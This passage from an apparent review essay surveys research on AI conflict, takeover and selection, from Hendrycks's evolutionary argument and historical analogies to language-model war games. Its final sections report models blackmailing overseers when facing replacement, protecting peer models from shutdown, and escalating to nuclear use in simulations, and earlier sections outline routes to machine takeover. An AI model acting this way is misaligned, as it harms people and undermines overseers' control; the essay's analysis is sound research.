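The remedies so far assume agents that reason well about other agents. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that present training methods produce such agents. In their account, developers mostly train AI systems against a world that doesn't react, with fixed data, fixed tests, and other agents treated as part of the environment. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems all adapt to what the new system does, so it has to act in a world it never trained in.

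One imagined scenario takes place on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done its own job perfectly.

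Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not simply predict how others would react, because no past data describe a world with that system in it, forecasts change the behaviour they predict, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to work through. They also don't expect competition alone to produce cooperation. Cooperation usually requires repeated dealings between partners who can recognise and punish each other, whereas AI systems often deal anonymously and their developers can retrain them.

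The argument is stronger as a criticism of how companies build AI than as a prediction about superintelligence. Trivedi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the system can anticipate everything except responses to its own deployment. A system defined with that limitation would unsurprisingly cope badly with others. A real superintelligence could keep learning from its rivals after release, and would have good reason to.

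They also use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. Cooperation in this sense can fail without any fighting. One of their examples is pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices high without communicating, so that customers pay more even though the algorithms aren't in conflict with each other.

### Humans among rival machines

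Rivalry between machines might protect people. If each new ASI has a 10% chance of sharing human interests and one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If twenty survive and their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one is friendly. Trivedi and colleagues make the related point that a single system whose alignment is subtly wrong has no competitor or outside check to limit the damage.

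But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, because developers who use similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes. Two friendly systems out of twenty might also hold only a tenth of the power. If settlements reflect strength, they could still secure a tenth of the resources, which might be plenty for humans. In an all-out war, the friendly systems would probably lose unless stronger ones needed them as allies.

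Machines that could make peace with each other could also combine against people. An AI can let a rival inspect a copy of its mind, and any agreement that required this would exclude humans, who can't offer one. Factions could use the same methods to agree to divide up human property or to stop competing for human workers. Ending that competition would remove the protection people get from being able to move between ASIs' territories. A faction would gain by breaking the agreement to attract those workers, but programs that can read each other are good at deterring such cheating.

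If the factions did fight, they could kill people without meaning to, by ruining the air and crops that people need and machines don't. People could also become targets because a machine cared about them. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the AI realises that anyone who can credibly threaten to kill many people could blackmail it, so it makes itself hate giving in to blackmail. That discourages threats, but people would still be the victims if someone carried one out. If the AI had a surrogate goal, such as caring about clouds, blackmailers could threaten the clouds instead. This would be safer for people, provided the blackmailers could be sure that the threat would work just as well.

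Torges points out that developers could avoid the problem by building one joint system instead of several rival ones. He thinks this seems better from an altruistic point of view, but sees at least weak reasons for developers to prefer separate systems designed not to fight. A joint system would also have no rivals to restrain it if its developers got its goals wrong.

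## Comparisons with evolution and human history

Bargaining models take each side's goals as given, but natural selection can produce goals without anyone intending them. If it shaped AI systems as it has shaped animals, they might come to compete for resources and resist removal, whatever their developers wanted. Human history is useful as a record of what happened when weaker groups met stronger ones, and of roughly how often rivals went to war.

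### Would selection make machines selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares AI systems with evolving species. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI development seems to meet all three. Companies adapt models to different jobs, developers reuse the designs and data of earlier models, and competitors imitate the products that sell. Retention requires only some resemblance between successive versions, so a new system doesn't have to be a copy of an old one.

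Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the tendency spreads. Hendrycks cites an estimate that a quarter of cub deaths happen this way. An AI system with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so he expects the less scrupulous system to win customers. A system that a company relies on every day is harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. He adds that software generations could pass in minutes, which would leave little time to notice a bad trend.

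He also expects conflict between machines. Animals put a lot of resources into claws, shells and toxins, often without leaving either side better off, and similar arms races could trap AI systems in perpetual conflict. Altruism can evolve in several ways, but he doubts that they would protect people. Animals return favours to partners who have something to offer, and they help their kin, but an AI system's kin would be other AI systems.

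Hendrycks bases his extension of Darwinism beyond biology on the Price equation, which describes how the average amount of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes to the trait as it is passed on, which for software include deliberate redesign. The equation applies to software as well as animals, but it doesn't determine whether either term is positive. If buyers drop AI systems that deceive them, deceptive systems leave fewer successors and selection favours honesty.

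The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make essentially this reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. For generations, people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. GPT-5 came from a company's decisions about what to build, test and sell, rather than from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

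They also point out that engineers make large planned changes and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection mostly works through small variations within a family line. But they don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select the most lethal AI systems while fully controlling how they reproduce.

Breeders would have to remove selfish AI systems fast enough to offset any advantage those systems have in spreading. Suppose, to use an invented number, that selfish systems spread 5% faster per generation than the others. If people remove a fraction k of the selfish systems in each generation, those systems multiply by 1.05 × (1 − k) relative to the rest. They decline as a share of the total only if people remove more than about 4.8% of them each generation.

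| Advantage of selfish systems | Share people remove | Relative growth per generation | Generations to pass half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.05 | 95 |
| 5% | 2% | 1.029 | 161 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.945 | Never |
| 20% | 10% | 1.08 | 60 |

Even mild screening can therefore work, if people can recognise what they are screening for. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that people can. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. In the example, selfish systems that usually passed the tests might be removed at a rate of 2% instead of 10%, and would spread.

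Boudry and Friederich object that an AI which hides its motives from its selectors must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. This objection holds against stories about scheming machines, but selection can favour faults without any scheming. If tests miss some kinds of fault, the systems that pass will tend to have those faults, just as insects that survive a pesticide tend to be resistant to it.

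### If AI systems escaped their breeders

In their original 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry agrees that an ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but disagrees with them about how close it is and whether people could cope with it.

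In Tierra, an early experiment in artificial life, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time in a closed computer environment. Selection produced parasites that nobody had designed, and then parasites of those parasites. This is good evidence that software can evolve selfish behaviour, but Tierra's programs were tiny and their survival didn't depend on whether customers wanted to keep them.

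Commercial AI looks more like breeding, though with very many breeders. Müller and colleagues note that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose learned numbers are public. Hobbyists, advertisers and criminals can select for traits that the original developer avoided. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks that many breeders with conflicting aims make it less likely that all AI systems would evolve in one direction. That weakens the forecast of a single selfish type, but it might make hostile machine factions more likely, since rival breeders would select for different loyalties.

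Another objection is that breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them harder to control, but making AI systems more intelligent could reduce the difference in intelligence that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs are far better than any grandmaster and still easy to control. Chess is a poor test, because a chess program chooses only moves. Companies now want AI agents that can work for hours without supervision, and an agent able to get around obstacles in its job may also be able to get around its operators.

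Müller and colleagues think the ecosystem scenario is close, partly because AI systems in experiments have copied themselves without explicit prompting. Evolution would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences, find computers to run on, and survive for many generations. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to decide when a system has enough of these abilities to need special controls. Without such thresholds, both sides can look at the same experiment and disagree about how near the danger is.

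Boudry expects some AI systems to "go feral" eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He accepts that trying to wipe them out would select for the ones that are hardest to destroy. But defenders and computer viruses have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails, so AI bred for docility might keep some of that docility after escaping.

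The comparison with viruses is reassuring about the near future, but less so about a successor machine civilisation, which would no longer need a host. Boudry acknowledges that our ancestors were an exception to his rule, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems that were more of a match for them than mammoths were for humans. If so, humanity's safety would depend on a war or a settlement between machine factions.

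Evolution produces competitors, but it also joins once-independent entities into single individuals, a pattern that Rainey (2026) applies to humans and AI in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. The mitochondria that supply energy in our cells descend from free-living bacteria. Neither partner can now do without the other, so they have little to fight about. People and AI systems could become more dependent on each other in a similar way. But a mitochondrion normally reproduces only along with its cell, while an AI system can spread to new computers even if its user has no children. The bacteria also lost nearly all of their genes and any future apart from the cell. A merger like that would be peaceful for humans but might not leave them in control.

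### A superintelligence that switches off its own ambition

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about machines that evolution didn't shape. Animals inherited the desire to go on living from their ancestors, whereas a designed system has only the goal its designer gave it. Menezes argues that a superintelligence would sooner or later discover how to change that goal, which is the easiest way to get a perfect score.

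His example is a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. The system scores 100 − n if it puts the tiles in order in n steps, and −n if the tiles are still out of order. The puzzle can be solved in two steps, for a score of 98. If the system can also replace the scoring rule with one that always returns infinity, no arrangement of the tiles could score higher. It makes that change, stops working on the puzzle and becomes inert. Human safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence could by definition find a way around them.

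Whether the system would rewrite its rule depends on which rule it uses to judge the change. Rewriting scores infinity under the new rule, but under the original it scores −1 instead of 98, because it uses up a step and leaves the tiles out of order. A system whose goal is to order the tiles would therefore leave the rule alone, while one whose only goal is a high score would change it. Menezes assumes that a superintelligence would be the second kind, whereas Bostrom assumes the first when he argues that agents protect their goals.

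Even a machine that wanted only a high score might be dangerous. It would have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off if it could set its score to infinity for ever and cared about nothing afterwards. But if its score depended on a number stored in a computer that people could reset, it would have a reason to guard the computer.

A company whose AI had stopped working would also restore an earlier version, change the design and keep whichever version went on working. This process would select for systems that don't fall into Menezes's trap. Menezes himself mentions the danger that a designed superintelligence might start an evolving population of machines before it discovers how to rewrite its own goal. The harder people make the goal to change, the more time it has to start one. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that every superintelligence would seek power, but not a reason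 to expect that most would be idle.

### When one group was much stronger

Neanderthals are the closest precedent for a species displaced by a more capable relative. They died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe. Researchers have proposed competition for food, climate change, disease, inbreeding in small groups, and violence as causes, but there is very little physical evidence that the two fought. Fighting may not have been necessary, since the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that a difference of about 2% in death rates could have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals in about a thousand years.

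Machines could displace humans much as modern humans displaced Neanderthals if they used land and energy slightly better each year and nothing limited their growth. But Neanderthals did not build modern humans, legally own the land they lived on, or have any way to limit the newcomers' numbers. Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together, which is why most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Machines might inherit human ideas, but human family lines couldn't survive by interbreeding with them.

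The Spanish conquests involved war, and AI researchers sometimes cite them as proof that a small force with better technology can take over a large society. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, made this case in a 2020 essay. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men.

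In both conquests, a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire of millions with the help of local allies, after disease or civil war had weakened it. The inhabitants of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out in 1520 and killed many of his men. He retreated to Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and returned with tens of thousands of local allies, who made up most of his army. Smallpox had meanwhile killed a large part of the capital's population, including the ruler who had expelled Cortés. In Peru, a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother had just divided the empire, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards.

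The use of local allies carries over best to machines. Tlaxcala had good reasons to join Cortés, and for a time it received privileges that other towns did not. A government losing a war might likewise accept help from a misaligned AI, and a company might protect one that made it rich. Critch and Tsimerman's story of the stolen AGI relies on such human supporters. The machines wouldn't have to be stronger than all of humanity if humans were already fighting each other.

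Other features apply less well to AI. Cortés could draw on ships, horses and recruits from beyond his enemies' reach, whereas an AI system today runs on computers in buildings that people own and guard. Smallpox spread without any plan, but a machine would have to make or obtain a pathogen to have the same advantage. Stories about successful conquerors also leave out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche in what is now Chile held off Spanish conquest for more than two centuries.

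Enslaved people who revolted were legally property, as AI systems are now. Most slave revolts failed. The Roman army defeated Spartacus in 71 BC and crucified about 6,000 captives along the road to Rome. Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831 lasted about two days. Owners had weapons, patrols and laws, and people who expected to lose seldom rebelled openly, however badly they were treated.

Nearly nine tenths of the people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, were enslaved when a slave revolt began there in 1791. The free population was divided, revolutionary France was in turmoil, and Britain and Spain soon invaded. France abolished slavery in 1794, partly to win the rebels' support, and many of them then fought on its side. A few years later Napoleon sent an army to regain control of the colony, and when news spread that France was restoring slavery elsewhere, both sides fought for total victory.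 Yellow fever destroyed much of the French army, and Haiti became independent in 1804. Its new ruler then had most of the remaining French colonists killed.

The settlement of 1794 failed because France, once it grew stronger, could take back what it had granted when it was weak. This commitment problem, caused by a shift in power, suggests that a legal right gives AI systems little security if people can withdraw it as soon as they feel stronger.

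The motives may not carry over to AI systems, though. Enslaved people had wanted freedom and safety for themselves and their families since before they were enslaved, and their owners couldn't change that. An AI system gets its goals from training, so developers have at least some chance of producing one that doesn't mind being property. They can also copy, inspect and restore a system in ways no owner could with a person. But many copies of one AI might be able to plan together more quickly than people on scattered plantations.

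Far more people escaped slavery through laws and wars among free people than by defeating their owners. Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and paid the owners £20 million. In the United States, abolition took a civil war, in which nearly 200,000 Black soldiers and sailors served on the Union side. If the comparison holds, the first large conflict over the status of machines might be between groups of humans. De Garis also expected a conflict between humans, but over whether to build the machines.

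### Losing without a fight

Machines that had no goals displaced horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and only about 3 million by 1960. Tractors, lorries and cars did the same work more cheaply, so owners bred fewer animals and sent many to slaughter. Some horses still live comfortably because people like riding them.

The comparison with horses applies to humans in one respect, the wage problem from the argument about comparative advantage. A horse could still pull a cart in 1950, but its work was often worth less than the cost of its feed. However, horses had no property, votes or lawyers, and it was people who decided how many tractors to build and received the gains. In an automated economy, humans would at first be both the workers whom machines replace and the owners of those machines. Their position would become more like that of horses only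 if ownership stopped giving them control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they have to keep people reasonably willing to take part. AI could remove this need while leaving elections and shops in place. As human wages fell, people's choices as consumers would also count for less.

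The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. But even an oil-rich autocrat needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A state with an automated army could do without the consent of soldiers and police as well as its citizens' taxes, and no past state has been in that position.

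Much depends on whether people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to another. It expects negative feedback too, such as workers who lose their jobs forming a movement that slows the technology down. It borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to go through. It also argues that a widespread belief that machines are about to take over might set off a social upheaval before any machine could, just as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

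This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but people would have to resist early, while governments and companies still needed them, because a strike has no effect on an employer that no longer employs people.

### How often do rivals fight?

Individual cases can support almost any forecast, so some writers count cases instead. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve of them (75%) ended in war. The exceptions were Spain overtaking Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtaking Britain, the Cold War, and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe.

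Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object to how Allison chose and classified the cases. Rivalries that ended in war are easier to remember than changes in power that caused no crisis. If he had missed eight peaceful cases, the share that ended in war would be 50%, and if he had missed 24, it would be 30%. Some of the cases also fit his pattern poorly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, the American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and Japanese leaders feared falling further behind. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growth, although Allison counts Germany as the rising power. Both cases support the theory that expected decline can lead to war, but not a simple rule about challengers overtaking leaders.

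Neither of the two cases since 1945 ended in war. Two cases are weak evidence, but nuclear weapons had made a great war much more destructive, which in the bargaining model widens the range of deals both sides would accept. Most of the twelve wars also stopped well short of existential conflict. France remained a great power after 1815, and Germany and Japan grew rich after 1945. Even if 75% were the right rate for war between machines and humans, it wouldn't be the rate at which one side destroyed the other.

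In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin compared recorded outbreaks of ethnic violence in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1979 with the number of neighbouring pairs of ethnic groups that might have fought. In an average year, about 5 pairs in 10,000 fought.

This figure can't be compared directly with Allison's, because it is a yearly rate and his covers whole rivalries, some of which lasted for decades. Over 50 years, a constant risk of 5 in 10,000 adds up to about 2.5%. The gap is still very large, and most of it probably comes from the choice of cases. Fearon and Laitin's pairs include many neighbours with no serious dispute, while Allison looked for rivals with a lot to fight about. Unrecorded outbreaks would also make the African rate too low.

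Fearon and Laitin attribute the usual peace to formal and informal institutions that stop a quarrel between two people from turning into a war between their groups. One of these is in-group policing, in which the victim of a robbery by a member of another group leaves the punishment to the thief's own people, who can identify him and want to avoid a feud. Machine factions might do this quite well, since they could keep records of what each system had done. It would work less well if the culprit had a million copies with the same goals, because the whole faction might then be inclined to commit the same offence.

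Neither count measures how likely a war with machines would be. The African groups were human neighbours of roughly comparable ability who traded, intermarried and had long experience of each other. A superintelligence overtaking its makers would be more like one of Allison's rising powers, but it could rise much faster and might not need its makers afterwards. The low rate of violence among neighbours may be a better guide to many similar AI systems that deal with each other every day. It is at least a reason not to assume that groups will fight simply because they are different.

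### Machines as heirs

Some people who expect machines to replace humanity don't consider it a defeat. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as children of our minds. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued in talks on "AI succession" that people should prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. The economist Robin Hanson sees future AIs as descendants of humanity who would inherit much of our culture. He argues that our biological descendants will probably also have values we would find strange, and that past generations had no right to stop their descendants from changing.

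Hanson's argument weakens the idea that a future without human values could come only from AI. It doesn't show that change through human descendants and change through AI would be equally large or fast. A child has human emotions and needs before its parents teach it anything, and it will need air, food and other people all its life. An AI system has only what its design and training give it. It may learn from human books to write about affection without feeling any. A misaligned system may inherit human knowledge without whatever made parents want to pass it on.

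Children also don't usually take over by removing their parents. Most people accept that the young will run the world because they expect to die of other causes first. If machines became self-sufficient within a few decades, many of the people they replaced would still be alive. Even in real families, parents haven't always relied on affection. In parts of early modern Europe, parents who handed over a farm often had a written contract listing the room, grain and firewood the heir would give them each year, and they could sue if the heir broke it. Humans who handed their economy to machines would need a similar promise, but the machines might control the courts that were meant to enforce it.

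Hendrycks rejects the view of machines as heirs for a different reason. He thinks its supporters confuse evolution with progress, when selection favours whatever spreads and has left people with a taste for too much sugar and a bias towards their own kind. He argues that machines selected in the same way might also suffer from endless competition. He also sees little reason to hurry, because even for someone who wanted machines to settle the universe, each year of delay would lose at most a few galaxies, while haste could lose everything.

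If most people came to see machines as humanity's heirs, conflict could become less likely, because people would not fight to prevent a future they welcomed. If only some people held this view, they would have a reason to help the machines against everyone else. Moravec and Sutton describe machines as inheriting from humanity as a whole, but a handful of companies could complete the transfer before most people had agreed to it.

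## Experiments on how current AI models handle conflict

Researchers can test some predictions about machines in conflict on current AI models. They have put language models (AI systems trained largely on text) in command of imaginary states, entered them in tournaments, and given them reasons to work against the people overseeing them. Nearly all of these experiments give the model a role in an invented scenario, so it is often hard to separate the model's own tendencies from the demands of the role.

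### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of one model in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, but the arms races show that copies of the same model can become rivals if people give them rival countries to run.

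*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

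In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
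| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and some of the higher levels are threats. A model that went straight to threatening the enemy's homeland would count as crossing the tactical threshold even if it fired nothing. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

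Two of the three all-out wars were accidents. Payne's game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more violent one, to represent technical failures and misunderstood orders. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 21 games had 46 accidents, all of them escalations, and that the totals count these as the models' own behaviour. Payne explains what happened in the two wars, but GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war in the table comes entirely from accidents.

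When the scenario had no deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models, but when there was a deadline it crossed the tactical threshold in every game and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have given a misleading impression of the model. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

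Some games tested the idea that a power shift can lead to preventive war. Payne found that the models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in all of these games. But the scenario included a warning to the rising power that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that warning when explaining its attack. This shows that the models could follow the logic of preventive war once it was pointed out, but not that they would arrive at it by themselves.

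### Where does the escalation come from?

Payne's rules gave the models little reason to make peace. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to how much further it went than its opponent, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but didn't destroy the territory in dispute. In the bargaining model, a war that destroys none of the prize leaves no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Mutual destruction also required both sides to choose all-out war on the same turn. A model that refused to concede may therefore just have been playing well under these rules.

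The models couldn't really negotiate, either. Neither side saw the other's announcement until it had fixed its own move for that turn.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that another cause is the text models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on enemies believing it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how humans would fight. That is a serious objection to using the games to plan for human wars, but it matters less here because the forecast is about machines.

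League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, played an informal game that turned out differently. Models playing two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

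League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the training text or the game's objectives cause the escalation. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, separately varying how it chooses its moves and who sets its goals. If objectives are the main cause, the war games would provide little evidence about whether an independent machine civilisation would fight, because nobody would set that civilisation's objectives for it.

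A much larger study also found less nuclear use than Payne did. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a real country should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions, which each model answered five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

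These rates aren't directly comparable with Payne's, which cover whole games. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have about a 28% chance of using them at least once in a 16-turn game, roughly the average length of Payne's. This explains part of the gap, but GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of Payne's games. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Payne's games had an opponent who kept attacking, a score to win and a deadline.

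The answers also varied with details of the question. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. When only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the crisis questions. With that much variation, a single game in each condition is weak evidence of a model's lasting tendencies, and Payne's 21 games cover many conditions.

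Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They cite a wargame of a US-China conflict by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

### Repeated games

The prisoner's dilemma has far fewer details than a war game, so its wording has less room to influence the players. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the game, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions against each other and against simple fixed strategies. Two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores could gain copies and weak ones could lose them.

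They mainly varied the chance that a match would end after each round. As in Salib and Goldstein's trading game, cooperation is the better strategy only if enough rounds are likely to follow. The table compares how often two models cooperated in the tournaments with the expected points from always cooperating and always defecting against an opponent that cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for ever. The expected points ignore the tournament's cap of 30 rounds.

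| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating once betrayal became the better strategy. OpenAI's model cooperated more than ever, and its copies died out, while Gemini's went from 2 of the 24 players to 16. This is a small example of selection favouring the less scrupulous system, as Hendrycks predicted, but the result depended on the conditions. When the chance of the game ending was 25%, the mix of players in the tournament with these two models didn't change.

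In the last tournament, Gemini and OpenAI's model played against Claude 3 Haiku, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini recognised that its opponents were capable and that cooperation would benefit it. A simpler explanation is that this tournament left out most of the fixed strategies, including several that defect without provocation, so Gemini had fewer defections to retaliate against.

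The models were small even for 2025, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions only once. They also told the models to maximise their own score, so the results show how well the models pursue a given goal more than which goals they would pursue without instructions. OpenAI's models also behaved inconsistently across the two kinds of game. The earlier model was most trusting when the game was likely to be shortest, whereas its successor, GPT-5.2, was most violent when a deadline was near.

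*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests a situation closer to that of machine factions that keep the peace by reading each other's code. Each model wrote a Python program to play a game such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program could analyse its opponent's code before acting. The models wrote programs that adapted to the opponent's code, so language models already have some of the skill that factions would need to keep the peace this way.

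But they exchange a short program, not the model that wrote it, so the experiment leaves out the harder problem of checking the model itself.

### Do models side with other models?

If AI systems were loyal to each other as a group, a conflict would more likely be between machines and humans than between factions of machines. Two lines of research might seem to suggest that AI systems have this loyalty.

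In 2026, researchers reported that some models acted to protect another model from shutdown, which they called "peer-preservation". This would be worrying whatever the reason, because developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another. Group loyalty is only one possible reason. A model might be reluctant to destroy anything valuable, or might find the other model useful for its task. It might also be continuing a story about AI comrades, like many in its training text. An experimenter could test these explanations by replacing the threatened model with a human colleague's job or an irreplaceable database. A model loyal to AIs in general would try harder to save the other model than the job or the database, and one loyal to its own lineage would try harder to save a copy of itself than a competitor's model.

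In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between items such as products and academic papers, based on descriptions written by humans or by language models. The models mostly favoured the items that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had described. The researchers warn that AI systems making economic decisions could end up discriminating against humans as a class.

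A model could produce this result by liking a certain style, without knowing or caring who wrote the text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines the same study's results and finds no detectable preference among models for their own writing over that of other models. If the models were forming factions based on lineage, they should have shown such a preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had earlier found that models recognise and favour their own text when they act as judges, so the question isn't settled for every task. Still, a taste that all the models share looks more like an effect of similar training than an alliance.

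The bias could still hurt people, in a way much closer to displacement than to war. If AI systems screened job applications and preferred machine-written ones, applicants who wrote their own would lose out even if no machine was hostile to them.

### Conflict with overseers

Experiments on disobedience are more relevant to a conflict between machines and their makers. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes chose harmful acts, including blackmail, in fictional workplaces where they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with their employer's. Some models acknowledged that an act was unethical and did it anyway. This weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's sensible moral answer.

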